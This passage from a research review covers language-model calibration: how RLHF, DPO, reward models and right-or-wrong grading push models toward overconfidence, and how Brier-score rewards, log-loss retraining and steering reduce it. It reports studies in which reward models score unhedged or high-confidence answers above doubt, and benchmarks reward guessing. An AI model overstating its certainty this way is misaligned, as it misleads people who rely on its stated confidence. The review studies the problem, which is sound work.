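A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) described a similar problem in a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The resulting token probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on several tasks. With two options, this divides the log odds by 2.5, which turns 90% into 71% and 99% into 86%. In the terms used earlier, the uncorrected curve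 had a slope of about 0.4 and an intercept near 0. The paper calls this a quick experiment and warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a temperature can't fix.

Later comparisons mostly agree. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 33-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model had an average confidence of 58.0% and an accuracy of 57.8%. Vicuna, a chat model built from it, had an average confidence of 76.3% and an accuracy of 58.6%. The gap grew from almost zero to about 18 points because confidence rose while accuracy hardly changed. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) shows overconfidence in several post-trained versions of Llama 3 and 3.1.

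These comparisons don't show which part of post-training is responsible. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it, one with supervised fine-tuning and one that also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model. Only the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, as pretraining does, while DPO's objective doesn't reward calibrated probabilities. The result is consistent with the idea that the training objective matters, but it comes from only one lineage.

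Not every post-trained model is badly calibrated. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call the problem universal, but they chose their four models for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent in their tests.

### Reinforcement learning concentrates probability

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the better one is right 60% of the time on questions of this kind. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the better answer with probability x, its expected reward is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1. Expected log loss, by contrast, is lowest at x = 0.6.

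In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best compromise between the reward and this penalty is a standard result:

new log odds = old log odds + (difference in expected reward ÷ penalty weight)

The table shows the probability that a model would assign to the better answer if each kind of training reached its optimum. The starting model is calibrated and the penalty weight is 0.5.

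| How often the better answer is right | Log loss | Reward with penalty | Reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | any value |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

With the penalty, the model is overconfident by 9, 13 and 8 points in the last three rows. This mechanism therefore predicts a uniform bias in the confidence of the chosen answer, with points below the diagonal at every confidence above 50%. The new log odds are 1.7 to 2 times too large throughout, so dividing them by a single temperature would nearly correct them. That may be why one temperature worked so well in the 2022 experiment.

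The prediction applies to token probabilities. It also applies to sampling agreement, because a model with concentrated probabilities repeats the same answer more often. It doesn't directly apply to stated confidence, since a model can give the same answer every time and still write "60%" after it.

Xiao and colleagues propose a related mechanism for training on human preferences. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a calibrated model would split its probability between the two 70 to 30. RLHF and DPO tend to push the preferred response's share above 70%, an effect called preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. The overconfidence they observe is consistent with this, but they don't separately test whether preference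 collapse carries over to answer letters.

Reasoning before answering can also concentrate token probabilities. A model's reasoning usually settles the final answer before the model writes it, so the words of the answer are easy to predict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found an ECE of 36 points for the token probabilities of a reasoning model that was right 63% of the time. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, nearly all its answers must have had probabilities near that limit. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* likewise predicts that reasoning can break calibration, because the model no longer has a probability for each answer before it starts to write. Reinforcement learning therefore may not be the only cause of overconfident token probabilities in reasoning models.

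### Reward models give lower scores to doubt

Reward models can also teach a language model to overstate its confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models usually gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, including when people had rejected the answer. A language model trained on these rewards can increase them by stating high confidence, however likely its answer is to be right.

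*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found something similar for words, except that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project rewarded the absence of doubt more than emphasis. It gave an average score of 4.0 to plain statements, 0.8 to emphatic ones and −1.9 to hedged ones. People relied on plain and emphatic statements about equally often (86% and 89% of the time) and on hedged ones only 10% of the time.

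This mechanism should raise stated confidence at every level and leave most answers at or near the top of the scale. Leng and colleagues observed this crowding on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning spread their stated confidence widely, while their counterparts trained on human preferences gave mostly high scores.

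The effect on ECE is less clear than the paper suggests. For Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after RLHF in nine of 12 comparisons, although the paper describes ordinary RLHF as making calibration worse. On math word problems with written reasoning, for example, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 44 to 26 points. Average confidence could have been close to 100% both before and after RLHF. If a model's stated confidence is always high, greater accuracy reduces its overconfidence.

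A better test changes only the reward model. In one version of the training, Leng and colleagues kept the usual reward model and asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama 3 then had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 22.2 points on CommonsenseQA. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 10 out of 10 would have an ECE of 22.5 points.

They then retrained the reward model to give better scores to high confidence on answers people had preferred and to low confidence on answers they had rejected. With this reward model, the same training gave an ECE of 12.1 points at almost the same accuracy, 77.1%. On science trivia, ECE fell from 9.6 to 2.7 points. The reward model's bias therefore caused part of the overconfidence. But the AUC on CommonsenseQA rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, so the new scores mostly lowered confidence overall and did little to separate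 right answers from wrong ones.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring, so developers who optimize for them encourage guessing.

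The argument is about when a model should decline to answer, though, not what confidence it should state. A model could guess at every question and still have a perfect reliability diagram, as long as it was right on 30% of the answers it marked "30%" and equally accurate about its other confidence levels. Right-or-wrong grading therefore doesn't predict a bias in any bin by itself. But it gives a wrong answer the same score whether the model stated 99% or 30% confidence, so it does nothing to correct overconfidence that has other causes.

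Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 90%. This rule rewards a model for answering only when p is above the threshold, but doesn't penalize it for estimating p at 99% when it is 91%.

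None of these mechanisms explains underconfidence such as o3's in the study by Michael and colleagues. Post-training evidently doesn't always end in overconfidence.

### What happens when the reward includes confidence

Damani and colleagues tested the role of the reward by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways. One version received the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other also had to state its confidence q, and its reward subtracted the squared error of that number:

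reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, so the subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the reward favors calibration. Its value is then p², so it also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the correctness part and the Brier part. With the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Log loss can't replace the Brier score here, because a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is lower than the 0 a model would get for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

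The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They also tested the models on six other question sets. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, the highest average confidence the model could have had.

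| Test and training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, base model | 39.7% | 53 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 100% |
| HotpotQA, reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 65% |
| Other sets, base model | 53.3% | 40 | 93% |
| Other sets, right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 46 | 100% |
| Other sets, reward with Brier score | 56.2% | 21 | 77% |

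After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's Brier score equalled its error rate and its AUC was 0.50, as they would if it stated 100% confidence every time. Its average confidence therefore exceeded its accuracy by about 37 points on HotpotQA and 46 on the other sets. When the reward also included the Brier score, the gap on HotpotQA was at most 3 points in either direction, and accuracy was nearly the same.

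The base model's stated confidence already exceeded its accuracy by around 53 points on HotpotQA. The good calibration of base models concerns their token probabilities, not the confidence they state. Pretraining teaches a model which numbers tend to follow a phrase such as "my confidence is" in human writing, and those numbers have little to do with the model's own accuracy.

Right-or-wrong training reduced this overconfidence on HotpotQA and increased it on the other datasets. Confidence rose by about 7 points in both cases, but accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA and hardly at all on the others. The same happened when Damani and colleagues trained on math problems, where ECE fell from 39 to 26 points on math and rose from 45 to 49 on other subjects. Whether this training appears to cause overconfidence therefore depends on whether the test resembles the training questions.

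The new version also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a number, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the model with the right-or-wrong reward, which lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. They also removed the analysis from the model trained with the Brier score, which raised its ECE from 3 to 9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

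Later methods vary this approach. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combination of correctness and Brier score. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), the model states its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The first target is the share of its attempts at the question that succeed, and the second is whether that particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, its first confidence should be 60%, but its second may need to be 20% if the attempt is flawed.

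On a set of math problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method with a single confidence estimate, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The methods it was compared with also rewarded calibration, so the result shows that the choice of target matters but doesn't show what made ordinary models overconfident.

### Repairing a model with log loss

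Another test is to take a model that preference training has made overconfident and train it further with log loss. Xiao and colleagues did this with four models, training each to predict the letter of the correct answer on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They report that one model had been through RLHF and the other three through DPO. They tested the models on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in the training.

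| Model | ECE, same sources | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, same sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 19.5 → 2.4 | 12.1 → 6.9 | 62% → 64% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 → 3.8 | 8.5 → 3.3 | 43% → 45% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 → 5.4 | 13.3 → 2.3 | 62% → 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 → 6.5 | 13.2 → 4.2 | 63% → 65% |

The diagram for the Tulu model shows clear overconfidence before the extra training and points close to the diagonal afterwards. Accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points, so the improvement must have come mainly from lower confidence. The models also did about as well as before in comparisons of answer quality, which suggests that models can be trained on human preferences without becoming overconfident.

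The experiment shows that log loss can undo the damage, but it doesn't show what caused it, since log loss would lower excessive confidence from any source. Log loss can also fail to fix calibration. When Xiao and colleagues trained the models to predict the text of the questions as well, accuracy rose to between 83% and 85% for three of the four models. Their calibration was poor without an added penalty for miscalibration, and even with the penalty their ECE stayed between 9 and 10 points.

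### What a model learns about its own accuracy

A model trained to report calibrated confidence may have learned to recognize its errors, or it may have learned only how often it is right on familiar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training each of ten open-weight models to predict its accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. Accuracy here means the probability the model gives to the correct option, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 100% on a single question.

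Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of the change may come from how confidence was measured, because the trained models gave their prediction through an added output instead of in words.

Yax and colleagues compared these predictions with the models' consistency, meaning how far a model concentrates its probability on one option:

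consistency = 1 − entropy of the answer probabilities ÷ log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. It doesn't depend on which option is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time therefore has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

For medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. For arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test was much closer to its training questions than the medical test was. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medical questions. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed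 consistency.

In the medical results, the model strongly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and slightly underestimated it on questions of middling accuracy. These results sort questions by true accuracy, whereas a reliability diagram sorts them by confidence. A model could therefore show this mix of apparent overconfidence and underconfidence and still be calibrated on average, if its predictions for consistent answers match how often such answers are right.

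That average may not hold on a new subject. Suppose 90% of a model's highly consistent answers are right in training, and it learns to give them 90% confidence. If only 70% are right in another subject, it will be overconfident by 20 points on them, and if 97% are right, underconfident by 7. Such shifts could explain part of the 21-point ECE that remained on unfamiliar question sets after Damani and colleagues' training, although neither study tests the connection. Yax and colleagues used modestly sized models that answered without reasoning. A model that reasons at length might detect some of the mistakes it would otherwise repeat.

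## How much of the bias comes from the way confidence is obtained?

The same model can have three different reliability diagrams, because training affects stated confidence, token probability and sampling agreement in different ways. Suppose a model reasons in writing before answering a multiple-choice question, and its reasoning ends at A in 60% of runs and at B in the other 40%. Once the text contains "so the answer is A", the output layer gives the letter A a probability of 99%.

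Sampling agreement for A is then 60%, but the token probability is 99% in every run that ends at A, and the model may state 90%. If A is right on 60% of questions like this, sampling agreement is calibrated, token probability is 39 points too high, and stated confidence is 30 points too high.

The token probability is so high because it leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the model will write. Averaging over the two kinds of reasoning puts it back:

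probability of A = 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 1% = 59.8%

This explains the overconfident token probabilities of the reasoning model in Damani and colleagues' study.

### Stated numbers cluster near the top

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work by Cacioli, which found that post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence in over 90% of their answers, whether right or wrong. If a model always states 100%, its diagram has a single point at the right edge, where the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the error rate, so the model can't look underconfident on any set of questions. Rounding stated confidence to multiples of 5% has a much smaller effect on the measured bias.

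Stated confidence can be about as well calibrated as token probability, as it was in *I-CALM* (2026) for GPT-4o mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions. The correlation between the two was only about 0.54, so they often ranked the same answers differently.

The direction of the error can also depend on the method. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) examined models that grade other models' answers. The confidence stated by the grading models was generally too high. Confidence estimated from agreement across samples was also too high for the Llama models, but too low for Qwen 32B.

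### Token probability depends on the text before the answer

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. They measured the answer's token probability after the question alone and after a prompt that asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions from four datasets, for 20 combinations of model and dataset.

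| Confidence | Average | Compared with accuracy | ECE (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the question alone | 14.9% | Below it in 18 of 20 combinations | 30.9 | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 73.2% | Above it in all 20 | 30.8 | 0.76 |

The overall gap can't exceed ECE, so average accuracy must have been between 42% and 46% given these figures. The token probabilities were roughly 30 points too low after the question alone and roughly 30 points too high after the full prompt. ECE hardly changed, although the direction of the bias reversed.

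The AUC shows that the text also changed which answers had the higher token probability. Most of that change came from the instruction to give a short answer. When the prompt included only that instruction and didn't mention confidence, the AUC was already about 0.72. This is likely because a chat model often replies to a plain question with a full sentence, so a bare name is an improbable way to begin, whether or not it is correct.

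Stated confidence had an ECE of 43.3 points. Its AUC was 0.70, so it looked better than token probability at ranking answers after the question alone and worse after the full prompt. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. None of the models reasoned before answering, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect in the opening example.

### Repeated runs can agree on a mistake

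Sampling agreement reflects uncertainty about which reasoning a model will write, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed data from 53 students who ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. Accuracy is how often the most common answer was right. The rows cover overlapping but not identical sets of questions.

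| Model | Agreement | Accuracy | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | +36 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | +30 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 79% | 58% | +21 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | +41 | 41 |

The gap is almost equal to ECE in every row, so nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence. Using only 50 runs per question inflates agreement by a few points at most, far too little to explain these gaps. The largest model's runs agreed with each other most often, but it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of the largest model's runs agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time.

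Many of these mistakes recurred when other students ran the same questions with their own prompts. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran them. Some of this agreement came from the position of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all orders on only 56% of 48 questions, and the mini version did so on 35%.

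Agreement between different companies' models is also weak protection against error. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the questions both answered, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, when about five would be expected by chance. Some answer keys may be wrong, which would make correct answers look like shared mistakes.

A smaller check on Claude models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 94% and an accuracy of 58%. Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of 63% and a lower ECE (24 points against 35). This check used only ten runs per question and couldn't control how randomly the models sampled their answers.

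Ding also compared three ways of obtaining confidence from GPT-4.1 mini on the same 50 GPQA questions. ECE was 30 points for sampling agreement, 32 for stated confidence and 39 for P(True), the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The differences are well within the margin of error, and 11 of the 50 questions had no usable stated confidence. All three methods were poorly calibrated on these hard questions.

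### More confidence in the model's own answers

Chat models usually receive text in a chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's replies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests whether this format contributes to overconfidence. It covers two models from each of three open-weight families: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion).

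The comparison covered three versions of each model: the base model, the post-trained model without the chat format, and the post-trained model with it. The first two differ only in post-training, and the last two mainly in the format. When confidence was measured from the token probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU, average ECE was 6.2 points for the base models, 19.3 after post-training, and 22.0 with the chat format added. Post-training therefore accounted for most of the increase.

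These figures appear to measure confidence in the chosen letter only, although the paper describes them as covering all four options. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 42 points. At that accuracy, a model that put all its probability on one letter would have an ECE of 42 points on its chosen letter, but only 21 points over all four options.

The next experiment changed who appeared to have given the answer. The answer was in the model's own reply in one version and in the user's message in the other. The models then rated the answer in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers. On MMLU, the models rated each of the four options in turn, so many of the answers in "their own" replies were ones they wouldn't have chosen.

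The table shows the increase in average confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The first four rows are averages over the six open-weight models.

| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without listed options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
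| MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average for phrases on MMLU. Results for individual models on MMLU ranged from 1.5 points (Llama 3.1 70B stating percentages) to 46 points (Qwen3 30B using phrases). Chat models often agree too readily with users, but this would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

Moving the answer to the user's message also improved calibration. These are the average ECEs on MMLU, in points:

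| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 39 | 34 |
| Post-trained, no chat format | 27 | 55 | 45 |
| Chat format, model's own answer | 29 | 61 | 50 |
| Chat format, user's answer | 19 | 43 | 24 |

Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the upward shift in confidence, but much of it remained. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100% because only one is correct, but the total was 198% to 315% for the model's own answers, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% for the user's.

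It can also lower confidence too far. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence on TruthfulQA, expressed in phrases, fell by 28 points, but its ECE fell by only 8. If every bin had still been overconfident, ECE would have fallen by at least 28 points, so at least one bin must now be underconfident.

One of the largest improvements needs confirmation. With phrases and the user's answer, Qwen3 4B had a Brier score of 0.06 on MMLU. The model picks the right option about 73% of the time, and a calibrated model with that accuracy would score about 0.11 if it only distinguished its choice from the other three options. The experiment also can't separate the effect of where the answer appears from the effect of wording, because one prompt asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

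Models may favor their own answers even when the author isn't named. When Kim and Kang tested this, models that had got a question wrong gave their own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. This gap is much smaller than most of the differences in the table.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about post-training. They compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the base versions. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Tao, Dong and colleagues had the models reason briefly before answering and averaged token probabilities over the whole response, so their measure partly reflected how predictable the wording was. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used only the probability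 of the answer letter, with no reasoning before it.

Tao and colleagues tried a fourth way to obtain confidence, in which a second model rates how certain the answer sounds from words such as "probably" and "might". This gave better calibration and discrimination overall than token probabilities or stated numbers. For small models, part of the good discrimination arose because they often ignored the instructions, and the second model rated those responses, many of which were wrong, as uncertain.

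### Components that raise stated confidence

If models express too much confidence in whatever they answer, the cause may be visible inside the network. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for it in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, two post-trained models with about 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and measured how the model's preference for high numbers changed. They defined this preference as the output layer's scores for numbers between 70 and 99 minus its scores for numbers between 0 and 30.

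They then selected the cases where the replacement sharply reduced the preference, and traced which components were responsible. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, and an MLP block, which processes that information further. In Qwen, the main components were MLP blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, they were MLP blocks and two attention heads in the middle and late layers. For each model, the components were largely the same on all three sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers on the two sets tested.

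Zhao and colleagues changed the ten most important components in two ways while the model was stating its confidence. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average output after the answer has been swapped. Steering makes a smaller change:

new output = old output − α × v

v is the average difference between the component's output with the original answer and its output with the replacement, and α sets the strength. The table shows ECE in points and includes a check on a 7-billion-parameter model. NQOpen consists of questions people typed into Google.

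| Model and questions | Before | Mean ablation | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 57.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 50.7 | 24.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 17.1 | 16.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 49.2 | 29.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQOpen | 55.1 | 37.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MMLU | 28.1 | 26.1 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 64.7 | 15.5 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQOpen | 62.6 | 61.5 | 10.9 |

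Llama's reliability curves moved much closer to the diagonal on PopQA and NQOpen, but less so on MMLU. The steering results are somewhat optimistic because they use the steering strength that worked best on the same questions used for evaluation.

Lowering ECE didn't always make confidence more informative. For Llama on PopQA, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced ECE from 6.3 to 2.0 points but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, so the stronger change probably made the stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

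The components seem to raise the model's confidence in what it has said, whether or not it is correct. This fits the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. In a further test on Qwen, Zhao and colleagues replaced the original answer with a plausible wrong one or an unrelated phrase, and the preference for high numbers fell by about as much as when they inserted the right answer.

It's unclear how far the findings extend to larger models. The 7-billion-parameter check covered only one family, and the important components differed between Qwen and Llama, so the same bias may come from different components in another model. Size had no consistent effect in the experiment on own and user answers. On MMLU, the larger Llama model favored its own answers less than the smaller one, but when Qwen3 expressed confidence in percentages or phrases, the larger version favored its own answers more. GPT-5.2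 showed the preference too, but OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so outside researchers can't look for the components that cause it.

### Why a flat curve is a different problem

Models differ widely in calibration even with a fixed prompt. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models the same 200 unpublished questions three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, with an ECE of 6.9 points and a smoothed curve close to the diagonal. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was almost as accurate (74.5%) but had an ECE of 14.1 points.

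Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recalling a particular word from a book, and facts it had no way of knowing. This could be a small uniform bias, but each type had only 50 questions, so chance could explain some of it. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25%, the probability that a random guess is right, although they were right more often than that.

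Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model with the nearly flat curve, was right 55% of the time and had an ECE of 34.4 points. It usually stated either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. An invented model with 200 answers shows why a shift can't correct a flat curve:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Gap after subtracting 15.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 55% | −30 | −45.5 |
| 90% | 140 | 55% | +35 | +19.5 |

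The average gap is +15.5 points, so the model looks overconfident overall. Subtracting 15.5 points from every answer's confidence makes the average gap zero, but it reduces ECE only from 33.5 to 27.3 points and makes the underconfident answers more underconfident. Calibrating the model would require replacing both confidence levels with 55%. Its diagram would then be perfect, but its confidence would still not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, since the AUC is 0.5 both before and after the change.

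A flat curve can also be mistaken for a uniform bias. If the model had stated only confidences between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy had been 55% at every level, every point would have been below the diagonal. Subtracting the average gap would have removed most of the error, but the model's confidence still wouldn't have helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This problem shows up in the AUC but not in the sign of the gaps.

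Stated confidence is also poorly calibrated in reasoning models. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 answers from six open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The questions covered medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. Stated confidence had the worst calibration of the methods they highlight, with an average ECE of 27.9 points. Its Brier score was 0.307, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%.

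The best calibration, an ECE of 14.8 points, came from a separate program that read the model's whole response and predicted whether the answer was right. The comparison favors such programs because they were trained on answers already marked right or wrong and could adjust their overall level of confidence, while stated confidence had no such adjustment. The difference in discrimination was smaller, with an AUC of 0.67 for the program and 0.60 for stated confidence.

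On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, nearly all the methods produced flat curves, including those trained on graded answers, so the way the models state their confidence can't be the only cause. Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out sampling agreement because generating many long responses to each question would have taken too much computation.

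## Are language models too cautious when they forecast events?

In most of the tests so far, models were overconfident. People who build forecasting systems often report the opposite fault, with event probabilities too close to 50%. For example, a model might give 70% to events that happen 80% of the time and 30% to events that happen 20% of the time. Its slope b on the log-odds scale is about 1.6, and its confidence in the favored outcome is 10 percentage points too low.

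In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system around GPT-4 and similar models that looked up news articles before forecasting. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system approached but didn't exceed the accuracy of human crowds. Models have improved since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, on a regularly updated set of yes-or-no questions about the future. Even if the two groups are equally accurate, that doesn't show whether either is too cautious.

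### Pushing averages away from 50%

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that corrects for caution. For each question, ten agents based on OpenAI's o3 search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervising agent looks up the points they disagree on and can replace their average with its own forecast if it is highly confident in that forecast. The last step multiplies the log odds of the result by √3, or about 1.73, which pushes the probability away from 50%. This adjustment, called extremizing when applied to averaged forecasts, is a form of Platt scaling with the slope fixed in advance and no intercept.

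Alur and colleagues took the multiplier √3 from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts, to avoid fitting one to their own test questions. The table shows how it changes individual values.

| Forecast | After the correction | The Brier score improves if such events happen more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | no change |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
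| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |

Forecasts below 50% move equally far in the other direction, so 30% becomes 19%. The last column shows the midpoint between the old and new forecasts, because whichever forecast is closer to the true frequency has the smaller squared error. If events forecast at 70% happen 74% of the time, the forecasts are too cautious, but using √3 moves them too far and makes the score worse.

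On 498 ForecastBench questions, the average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and the correction lowered it to 0.1076. A multiplier fitted to the same questions, leaving out each question in turn, gave 0.1071, hardly better. The paper also lists 0.1076 as the score of the complete system. If that figure includes the supervising agent, which lowered the score to 0.1125 on its own, the correction still accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement.

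The largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. There is little to gain near the ends of the scale, because a forecast of 97% for an event that happens has a squared error of only 0.0009. The correction makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse. If a model gives 40% to an event that then happens, multiplying the log odds by √3 lowers the forecast to 33% and raises its squared error from 0.36 to 0.45.

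Alur and colleagues also looked for the multiplier that would have worked best on these questions. It was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question. They give no margin of error for either number. With 498 independent forecasts spread evenly from 10% to 90%, the standard error of a multiplier near 2.27 would be about 0.2. Many ForecastBench questions come from the same few data sources, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The difference between the two multipliers is therefore only suggestive.

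### Why an average can be too cautious when each forecast is calibrated

The superforecasters' result suggests that extremizing corrects for more than a habit of language models. An average forecast can be too cautious because each forecaster hedges, or because each is calibrated but knows only part of the available evidence. Separate 2014 papers by Baron and colleagues and by Satopää and colleagues studied extremizing as a way to correct averages of human forecasts.

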